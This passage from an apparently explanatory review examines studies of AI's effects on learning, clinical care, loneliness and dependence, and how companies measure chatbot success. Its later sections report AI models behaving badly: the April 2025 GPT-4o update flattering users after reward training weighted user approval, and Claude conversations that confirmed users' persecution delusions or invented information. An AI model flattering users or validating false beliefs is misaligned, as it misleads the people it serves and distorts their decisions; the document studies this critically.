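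These findings are compatible with the null result in *Echoes of AI*. A project that accepts AI-assisted changes much faster may become harder to manage even if each change is no harder to extend than a handwritten one. But the second programmers in that experiment had to work without AI. Most programmers now have an assistant when they maintain code, and it may help them navigate a larger system. The experiment also dates from late 2024, before agents that write whole features by themselves were widely used.

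### What people did with personal advice

A chatbot's advice about changing jobs can sound equally sensible whether it turns out well or badly. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned most people to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group to discuss hobbies. They followed up with users two to three weeks later.

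About 95% of participants answered the follow-up survey. In the groups that discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. People did not seem more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% followed advice that an automatic grader rated as high-stakes, and 62% of people with the most severe problems followed the advice they received. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified.

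Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being. By the follow-up the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. From an immediate survey alone, it would have seemed that talking to a chatbot about your problems makes you feel worse, but the effect was mostly temporary. In the maths trial, by contrast, the later measurement showed a harm that was not visible in the practice grades.

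People who said they had followed the advice reported better well-being at the follow-up. But Luettgau and colleagues found that the difference between people who followed the advice and those who didn't was at least as large in the hobby group. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better. The researchers could randomly assign conversations, but not whether people followed the advice.

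The trial compares two kinds of conversation with a chatbot, so it cannot show whether either was better than no conversation or a talk with a friend. Another model also checked each reply and replaced any that seemed harmful, a safeguard that ordinary users don't have. The researchers later judged that 0.09% of the replies were potentially harmful, and that 22 participants would have seen at least one without the filter. The finding that the advice did no lasting damage therefore applies to one filtered conversation among members of the general public.

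### Fewer clinical errors and the patients' own reports

In medicine, researchers can grade a decision from the notes and then ask the patient how it turned out. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, did both at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Their tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician can ignore, and red for a serious risk alert the clinician must read before continuing. The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, about half of whom had the tool.

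Penda had tested an earlier version by grading the model's feedback directly. Its quality team reviewed 100 cases, gave 64 the top score and found none unsafe. Yet clinicians used that version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback. Good advice alone was not enough to improve care, which is a reason to grade the visit as well as the advice.

In the later study, independent physicians read the notes and looked for errors. The table shows how many fewer errors they found when the clinician had the tool, and how many visits it took to avoid one.

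| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits lowers the error rate by 5.5 percentage points. If that drop is 16% of the original rate, about 35% of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error. The same calculation gives about 55% for treatment errors.

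The difference in what patients reported was much smaller. When Penda phoned them, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement in care may change few of these answers. A study would need about 24,000 patients in each group, more than all the visits in this study, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. It would need still more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The follow-up calls therefore neither confirm nor rule out a benefit to health.

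The notes could also have improved more than the care did. AI Consult prompts clinicians when a record is incomplete, and a physician who reads only the record cannot tell whether the clinician failed to ask a question or asked it but did not write it down. This may partly explain why history-taking errors fell the most.

Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenAI or Penda, also report that the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it. They think clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. That would be the opposite of what happened to the students using GPT Base, but the clinicians still had the tool. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that don't trigger a red response. Taking the tool away for a few weeks and grading the visits again would show how much the clinicians themselves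 had improved.

### Who grades, and when

A grader who knows that AI was involved may judge the work too harshly out of distrust, or too kindly out of enthusiasm. Researchers can prevent this by hiding AI's involvement from the grader, known as blinding, though this is easier in some studies than in others.

| Study | Who or what judges | When | What could influence the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
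| Bastani and colleagues | An exam | After practice with AI | Students know they have lost the tool |
| Liu and colleagues | Three problems with right answers | Within minutes | Participants lose the tool without warning |
| Shen and Tamkin | A quiz with a marking scheme fixed in advance | Right after the task | Participants know whether they had AI |
| Borg and colleagues | Another programmer and automatic checks | Within about three months | The author is unknown, but the style may suggest AI |
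| Luettgau and colleagues | The user | After two to three weeks | Users know the advice came from AI |
| Korom and colleagues | Physicians and patients | After the visit | The notes may reflect the tool's prompts |

Researchers can't hide from students that the assistant has been removed, but they can make the groups' experiences more alike. Liu and colleagues did this by giving the control group a sidebar that was later removed too. In the clinic study, the physicians worked from notes with the patient's identity removed. This protects privacy, but it does not hide which notes were written with AI if those notes tend to be longer or follow a recognisable pattern. Researchers could test the blinding by asking graders to guess which notes had AI help. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding has worked.

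One comparison in Luettgau and colleagues' trial is less open to this bias. The researchers varied whether the chatbot could see participants' personal details. The reported rate of following its advice was 77.7% with those details and 73.6% without. Everyone who discussed a problem knew they were talking to an AI, so general trust or distrust of AI cannot easily explain the gap. Some bias is still possible, because participants might have noticed that the chatbot knew details such as their age.

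Using a model instead of people would make delayed grading cheaper, but it can change the result. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the visits, it found 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, whereas the physicians found 13% fewer. For diagnostic errors, the figures were 19% and 16%. AI Consult runs on an earlier model from the same company as GPT-4.1, and related models may apply similar standards for what a good note contains.

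Tests without AI also work only if people don't use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. This cheating usually makes the groups look more alike, so a study that doesn't check for it may miss a real effect. Checking is harder when people take the test months later and at home.

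The longer researchers wait to measure an outcome, the more other events add to its variation. Suppose that an assistant lowers exam scores by two points, and that a week later the scores have a standard deviation of 10. The effect size is then 0.2, and researchers need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If different teachers and jobs have raised the standard deviation to 14 after a year, the same two-point loss has an effect size of 0.14, and they need about 770. The larger study may still be needed, because a test after a week could miss a loss that takes a year to develop. Testing the same people at both times would reduce the number required, since their earlier scores explain some of the later variation.

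### What a later judgement can miss

The cause of a known outcome can still be unclear. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, by the follow-up, about 6–8% of people in each group had crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety or had clearly worse symptoms. The rates were similar whether people had discussed a personal problem or a hobby. Someone who investigated only the people who got worse after asking for advice might have blamed the chatbot for many of those cases. Comparing groups avoids this mistake when estimating the average effect, but it cannot show whether the advice harmed any particular person.

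People who drop out before the follow-up create a different uncertainty, which grows with their number. With 95% of participants answering, the true advice-following rate was between about 72%, if none of the missing people followed the advice, and about 77%, if all of them did. If an outcome were known for only a third of participants, the same calculation would give a range too wide to be useful. The missing people may also be the ones who matter most, since a patient who gets much worse might go to a hospital and not answer the clinic's call.

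Harms that nobody notices are the hardest to grade. Korom and colleagues describe a visit in which a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic from a prescription. If the clinician had prescribed it, the patient would probably have recovered and told the caller that she felt fine. The physicians reading the notes could catch such an error because they knew what the treatment should have been. Likewise, without an exam and a control group, the students who used GPT Base would not have known how much they had failed to learn.

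Personal advice can rarely be checked against a known right answer. A man who follows a chatbot's suggestion to stay in his job may be content two years later and never find out that he would have been happier elsewhere. Simulated hindsight can show an evaluator the options that a user turned down, but in real life no one can observe how the man would have fared in another job.

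## Repeated surveys and measures of reliance

Researchers can't score loneliness and dependence against correct answers, so they mostly have to ask people about them. A single survey can show whether people who use chatbots more are also lonelier, but results differ between surveys. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes a survey of 404 people in which those with longer chatbot sessions reported more problematic use, which was associated with more loneliness. Neither survey can show whether the chatbot use or the loneliness came first.

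A panel survey asks the same people the same questions in repeated rounds, called waves. It can show whether heavier use of a language model comes before loneliness or after it. This order does not prove that one causes the other, since something else may cause both, but it rules out some explanations that a single survey leaves open.

### How a cross-lagged model works

Researchers often analyse panel surveys with a cross-lagged model. For chatbot use (U) and loneliness (L), it consists of two equations:

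Lₜ₊₁ = a₁ + b₁Lₜ + c₁Uₜ + e₁

Uₜ₊₁ = a₂ + b₂Uₜ + c₂Lₜ + e₂

Here t is one wave and t + 1 is the next. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ measure how much loneliness and chatbot use persist between waves, a₁ and a₂ are constants, and e₁ and e₂ cover everything the model leaves out. If c₁ is positive, then among equally lonely people, those who use chatbots more tend to be lonelier at the next wave. If c₂ is positive, then among people with the same level of use, the lonelier ones tend to use chatbots more at the next wave.

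Suppose the waves are four months apart and both scores are in standard deviations from the average, so the constants are zero. Let b₁ = 0.6, c₁ = 0.1, b₂ = 0.5 and c₂ = 0.15. A woman starts with average loneliness and chatbot use one standard deviation above average. The model predicts the following scores for her.

| Wave | Use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
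| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

For example, her loneliness at the third wave is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.11. Both links are positive, but they are too weak to sustain each other, so her loneliness does not keep growing. If she kept her use at one standard deviation above average, her loneliness would rise towards 0.25 and level off.

The basic model can mistake lasting differences between people for effects. Someone who lives alone may be lonelier and use chatbots more at every wave, even if neither loneliness nor chatbot use causes the other. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness in older adults* adds a random intercept to separate each person's usual levels of internet use and loneliness from temporary changes. The cross-lagged coefficients then show whether people who go online more than they usually do tend to be lonelier than they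 usually are at the next wave.

### A year of social chatbot use

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia. In each of four surveys, they reported how often over the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey.

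Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection.

| Measure of loneliness | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

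Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a sense of social connection is part of a person's fairly stable self-image, while feelings of isolation change more easily. She would therefore expect chatbots to affect feelings of isolation first.

Measurement error could produce the same pattern. An answer to one question is a noisy measure of how isolated someone is, so adjusting for it accounts for only part of their earlier isolation. If isolated people use chatbots more, their chatbot use will partly reflect the isolation that the adjustment missed, and it will seem to predict later isolation even if it has no effect. A broader and more stable measure leaves less room for this error. Repeating the study with several questions about emotional isolation would help separate the two explanations.

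Folk and Dunn accounted for some major life events, including moving home, a breakup, a new relationship and becoming a parent. A breakup tended to precede a drop in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, which is evidence against breakups causing both. Other changes, such as an illness or a lost job, could still make someone both lonelier and more likely to use a chatbot. Only 979 people completed all four surveys, and the researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

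A statistically significant link can also be small. The Association for Psychological Science reports that even small increases in chatbot use made a difference to loneliness, but this does not show how much lonelier people became. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links in both directions, so the direction of Folk and Dunn's result is not unusual.

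Short experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, a summary of the research on an app maker's website, describes a week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues that 922 people completed. On four of the seven days, participants were significantly less lonely after talking to a chatbot than the control group. A chatbot could well comfort someone for an evening but leave her lonelier after a year if those evenings replace time with friends. Another of Dunn's studies randomly assigned university students to a supportive chatbot, another student or a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

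### Users of a companion app

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the size of such links. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured how intensively participants used chatbots, whether they did so for company, and how much they confided in the chatbots.

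People who used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for company a year later (β = 0.32), and those who used them for company at the start used them more intensively a year later (β = 0.40). Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217, an increase that a single survey would have missed.

The links to well-being were much weaker. Zhang and colleagues found no significant direct link between intensive use at the start and well-being a year later (β = −0.03), after adjusting for earlier well-being and later use. They did find an indirect link of the same size through continued use. If well-being follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.03 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th.

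They also propose that chatbots displace human company. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and those who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.15). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about −0.02 between chatbot use and well-being. But the second survey measured all three at once, so this part of the study, like a single survey, can't show which change came first. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and then turned to the chatbot.

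The result can also depend on what researchers ask about the chatbot. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* measured how supported students felt by chatbots, rather than how much they used them. According to Moen, the 1,200 students answered three surveys about eight weeks apart. Those who felt more supported were less lonely in the next survey, but they also became more anxious about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness. The benefit appeared only among students who already had strong support from other people.

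### OpenAI's survey and usage records

People often misjudge how much they use a chatbot, but a company can check its usage records. OpenAI did this in its part of the 2025 project that included the 981-person trial. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* names Jason Phang of OpenAI among the researchers. According to Moen, the analysis covered more than 3 million conversations and 4,076 survey responses. A small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less socialising.

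Linking the survey to usage records makes the measure of use more reliable, but people answered the survey only once, so the data can't show whether heavy use or loneliness came first. People who choose to answer a survey about their feelings towards ChatGPT may also differ from those who ignore it.

Nobody could read millions of conversations, so the team used automated classifiers, which are programs that label conversations for signs such as emotional language. When a sign is rare, even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 conversations show real dependence, and that a classifier catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It then flags about 29 conversations, and fewer than a third of those show real dependence. The raw count would be far too high, though comparisons between groups can still be valid if the classifier makes these errors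 equally often in each group.

OpenAI also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Researchers can use such usage records to see whether someone talks to the chatbot more often or more emotionally over time, but they need to repeat the questionnaire to learn whether the person feels lonelier. Changes among heavy users are also hard to interpret, because people selected during a period of unusually high use tend to cut back afterwards regardless of the product's effects.

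### What dependence scales measure

Researchers have written several questionnaires to measure dependence. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones.

| Scale | Questions | Basis or focus |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Psychiatric criteria for addiction |
| PUCAI-6 | 6 | A scale for social media addiction |
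| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 | Research on smartphone and social media addiction |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | 11 | Preoccupation, harm to daily life and discomfort without AI |
| LLMs Dependence Scale | 18 | Addiction theory and trust in computers |
| LLM-D12 | 12 | Dependence for tasks and dependence for company |

Liebherr and Ali (2025) developed LLM-D12, a 12-statement questionnaire, because they thought symptoms of addiction were too narrow a basis for describing people's relationships with language models. Six statements concern instrumental dependency, such as feeling less confident about decisions without the model, and six concern relationship dependency, such as treating the model as a genuine companion. People rate each statement from 1 to 6, so the score for each type of dependency is between 6 and 36.

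Reliance on a model for tasks and reliance on it for company need separate scores. A programmer might score 30 for tasks and 8 for company, and a lonely widower 10 and 28. Both people total 38, but they use the model for different reasons and would need different help, if any.

Tran and colleagues tested the Spanish version on 386 people. The answers fitted the division into two halves, and answers within each half were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha of about 0.85, where 1 is the maximum). Consistency shows that the questions measure something in common, but not that it is harmful. The researchers included only people who used a model regularly or felt they relied on one heavily, so the average score does not describe the general public.

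### When the measures disagree

Usage records don't require people to judge their own dependence, but people can use a model often without needing it. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link Between Social Anxiety and Psychological Resilience* therefore treats daily use and dependence as separate measures, and warns against interpreting a high dependence score as addiction.

A third method tests whether people accept wrong advice. Participants answer a question, see the model's answer and decide whether to change their own. The researchers make some of the model's answers wrong on purpose and calculate

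over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

The overall acceptance rate would not be enough to measure over-reliance. Suppose that 5 of 20 answers are wrong. One participant accepts all 15 correct answers and one wrong one, and another accepts 11 correct answers and all five wrong ones. Both accept 80% of the advice, but their over-reliance rates, the share of wrong answers they accept, are 20% and 100%. In a similar task by Akbulut and colleagues, an AI suggested impossible uses for a household object. Participants who suspect a test may check answers more carefully than they would at home.

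The same person can count as dependent by one of these measures and not by another. Imagine a translator who uses a model for five hours a day, which puts her among the heaviest users in the usage records. She scores 33 out of 36 for instrumental dependency, because she would struggle to meet her deadlines without the model, and 7 for relationship dependency. Yet she knows both languages well and rejects nearly every wrong translation in a test. A man who asks a chatbot one medical question a week could have low use and low scores but be unable to spot a wrong answer.

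Different measures of reliance gave different results in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records did not confirm this, and the groups' scores for problematic use did not differ significantly.

### Is it attachment or addiction?

Some psychologists think that researchers have borrowed clinical terms too readily. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the evidence does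 not establish true attachment or a distinct addiction.

In attachment theory, attachment requires more than fondness or frequent use. A person attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, feels secure enough with them to explore the world, and suffers when separated. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% felt moderate to high social support from it. Feeling supported is consistent with both attachment and ordinary companionship.

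The signs of addiction are losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing it despite harm. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users reacted with grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal but accepts that they may not amount to a diagnosis. People can also react this way to losing something they value and use in moderation.

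The review is better evidence that these conditions remain unproven than that they don't exist. The reviewers did not aim to find every study, and they had to reconstruct their selection because they no longer had the records of their original search. The review covers work only up to 2025, before either of the year-long panels was published. Shen (2026), who studied users' own accounts of chatbot addiction, acknowledges the risk of treating everyday behaviour as a disorder but warns against leaving real problems undiagnosed.

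To establish attachment, researchers would have to test all four parts of the definition. Kirk and colleagues' questions about separation distress cover only one. Researchers could put long-term users under mild stress, such as by asking them to prepare a speech, and randomly assign each person either their usual chatbot or an unfamiliar one that runs on the same model. If the usual chatbot calmed people more, the comfort would come from that particular relationship and not just from having any chatbot to talk to. Researchers could also test whether people take on harder challenges when they know their chatbot is available.

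Evidence for addiction would have to come from people whose use appears to be out of control. Clinicians could interview them repeatedly, compare their accounts with usage records and ask relatives about missed work or neglected children. Failed attempts to cut down would be stronger evidence of addiction than long hours of use. Zhao and colleagues' trial shows that many daily users can stop for two weeks when paid, but it excluded anyone who refused to try.

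To count as a distinct disorder, chatbot addiction would also have to explain harm that existing diagnoses do not. Tran and colleagues found that people who scored higher on either half of the LLM-D12 questionnaire also scored higher for internet addiction, so LLM-D12 may partly measure internet addiction. Researchers could follow heavy users for a year or more and test whether loss of control over chatbot use predicts later harm among people who began with similar levels of depression and general internet use.

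## Usage records: return rates, ratings and conversation logs

A company that runs a chatbot can record every visit, rating and conversation. Developers use these records to decide which version of a model to release, even though visits and ratings are only indirect signs of whether users are better off.

### How to calculate retention

To calculate retention, an analyst takes a cohort, meaning a group of people who started using the product in the same period, and counts how many of them use it again later:

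retention in week k = cohort members active in week k ÷ all cohort members

People who have stopped using a chatbot still count in the denominator of its return rate. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 new users to version A of its chatbot and another 1,000 to version B.

| Users active | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Week 1 after that | 500 (50%) | 540 (54%) |
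| Week 4 | 350 (35%) | 400 (40%) |
| Week 12 | 300 (30%) | 360 (36%) |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in week 12 runs from about 2 to 10 percentage points, so version B very probably brought more people back. The table does not show whether the extra 60 users found version B more useful, opened it out of habit or had come to depend on it. Worse answers can also raise retention if people have to come back to finish a task.

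Companies often report the number of daily users, which is even harder to interpret. A thousand people who visit once a week and 143 people who visit every day both produce about 143 daily users. An advertising campaign raises the number without changing how anyone uses the product.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. But the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Ignoring time spent removes a reason to prolong conversations, but the company still has an incentive to make people feel that they need to come back.

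Results also depend on when analysts measure use. *Bloom* (2025) compared two versions of a behaviour-change app over 28 days, one with a language model and one without. On the first day, people with the language model used the app for 428 seconds and those without it for 126, a ratio of about 3.4. By day 28, use had fallen to 146 seconds with the language model and 12 without, a ratio of about 12. The language model evidently kept people using the app, but usage records cannot show whether it changed their behaviour.

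### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o partly because of high ratings and return rates, then withdrew it within days. The two accounts of the episode are OpenAI's own and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation for which the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

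OpenAI wrote that it had been trying to improve how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

A small change in the weights given to the primary signal and user feedback can reverse what training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user feedback, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, training favours the honest answer when the primary signal has more than 60% of the weight, and the flattering one when it has less.

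| Weight on primary signal / user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

In this example, training favours flattery when user feedback has more than 40% of the weight. OpenAI did not publish the weight it actually gave to user feedback.

The new model did well in offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

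The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would soon reach paying ones, Fortune reported.

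The newspaper's account, in which the update has the internal name HH, differs from the company's in several places.

| | OpenAI's account | New York Times account |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees |
| Testers' doubts | Some testers felt that something was off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off, according to a member; three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy |
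| Cause | Several changes together weakened the primary reward signal | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users had liked |
| Version restored | An earlier version with more balanced behaviour | A version from late March, which was also among those Altman publicly called too sycophantic |

The two accounts of the testers' doubts are hard to reconcile. Both could be accurate if the discussion in the chat channel never entered the formal test results, but the employees' version suggests that the company had a clearer warning than it later described. The claim that daily returns rose comes only from what employees told the newspaper, since OpenAI's account gives no return rates for this update. Neither source gives the size of the rise or the length of the test.

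Users in the A/B test liked a model that the public ridiculed within two days. One possible reason is that each person in the test saw only their own conversations, in which a compliment can seem deserved, while after the release people could compare the compliments they had received. The loudest complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and the average user may have kept liking the model. The quick rollback shows that a company can catch a conspicuous change in tone after release, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone would catch a subtle one, since OpenAI put the March version back into service.

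Leaving thumbs-up clicks out of training would not have removed the problem entirely, because choosing between finished models also affects what users get. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update, tests of intelligence and safety narrowed them to a handful, and one called HH stood out in the A/B test. If five versions differ at random in how much they flatter, and flattery alone determines the return rate, the winner will be about 1.2 standard deviations more flattering than the average version. Real versions also differ in usefulness, which weakens the effect, but a company repeats the selection with every update.

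### Is long-term satisfaction a better target?

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation of the problem, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not define the term, which could mean asking people for another rating after a month or counting how many renew their subscriptions.

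Either measure would help detect some of the failures that immediate ratings miss. A traveller who finds out that her connection was impossible will lower her rating, and people who tire of a chatbot's jokes may cancel. But a person who depends on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic chatbot kept rating it well for three weeks while reporting less satisfaction with their social lives than the neutral group. Fortune (2026) quotes a GPT-4o user who wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". A satisfaction survey would count that user as a success whether the bond was helping or isolating them.

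A reasonable reply to this objection is that adults often know what is good for them, and a company that overrides years of satisfaction because it suspects dependence is substituting its judgement for theirs. The company would have a better basis for that judgement if it also asked users about things the chatbot does not provide, such as time with friends, and whether they had tried to cut down and failed.

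Daily use remained a goal at OpenAI after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that in December Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". By then he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals.

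The signals included users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT prompted users to make millions of times a day. People involved in the training told the Journal that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. Yet the approach had considerably increased the number of daily users. So popularity can grow without much gain in measured ability, though some of the growth may reflect real improvements that those tests don't measure, such as clearer writing.

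Outsiders have had to rely on leaks because OpenAI holds the records. That may change, because 42 state attorneys general demanded its records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Return rates don't measure the content of conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that might disempower users, which they defined as leading users to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

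A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user acting on a false belief or writing that she regretted sending a message.

| Type | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The model confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.048% |
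| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the model | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe types, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In the most worrying cases, the model told users over dozens of exchanges that the government or their relatives really were persecuting them. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending the next one.

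About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An average across all topics can therefore fall just because more programmers sign up.

Sharma and colleagues point out that even at the low rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The number of people affected is unknown because the researchers did not link conversations by the same user. If such conversations occurred at random, about a fifth of people who have 300 conversations a year would have at least one. If they all came from the same few users, the share would be tiny, but those users would have them repeatedly, which may be more serious for them. Only linked records can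 distinguish the two cases. OpenAI's estimates of distress, by contrast, count users rather than conversations.

The classification is also approximate. A small model first discarded conversations that looked irrelevant, keeping almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs. A larger model then rated the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard because "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". The model's mistakes included returning conversations in which the user was the master and the AI the servant when it searched for users who treated the AI as their master.

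### A rising trend with several explanations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to study a longer period, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment also became more common in the summer, then declined towards the end of the period.

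Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 may have contributed to the increase, which happened at about the same time. But the release alone should have changed the rate almost at once, and the rise took several months. A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics.

Users also showed more signs of vulnerability, such as a crisis or isolation. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives became that much harder within a year. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings.

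The trend could arise even if the number of troubling conversations stayed the same. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 have potential for disempowerment and 400 contain ordinary mistakes that users complain about. If a better model avoids the mistakes in 300 of those 400 conversations, and users then leave those 300 unrated, the 50 rise from 5% to 7.1% of rated conversations. To rule this out, Anthropic would need a random sample of all conversations from each month, rated or not.

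### Approval, regret and false beliefs

In the same ratings, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation, for all three types and across all topics. A person who asks whether her partner is a narcissist may well prefer a firm yes over being asked what she wants from the relationship. But the comparison doesn't show how she would have rated a more careful answer. She may also have liked some other part of the conversation, since a rating applies to the whole of it.

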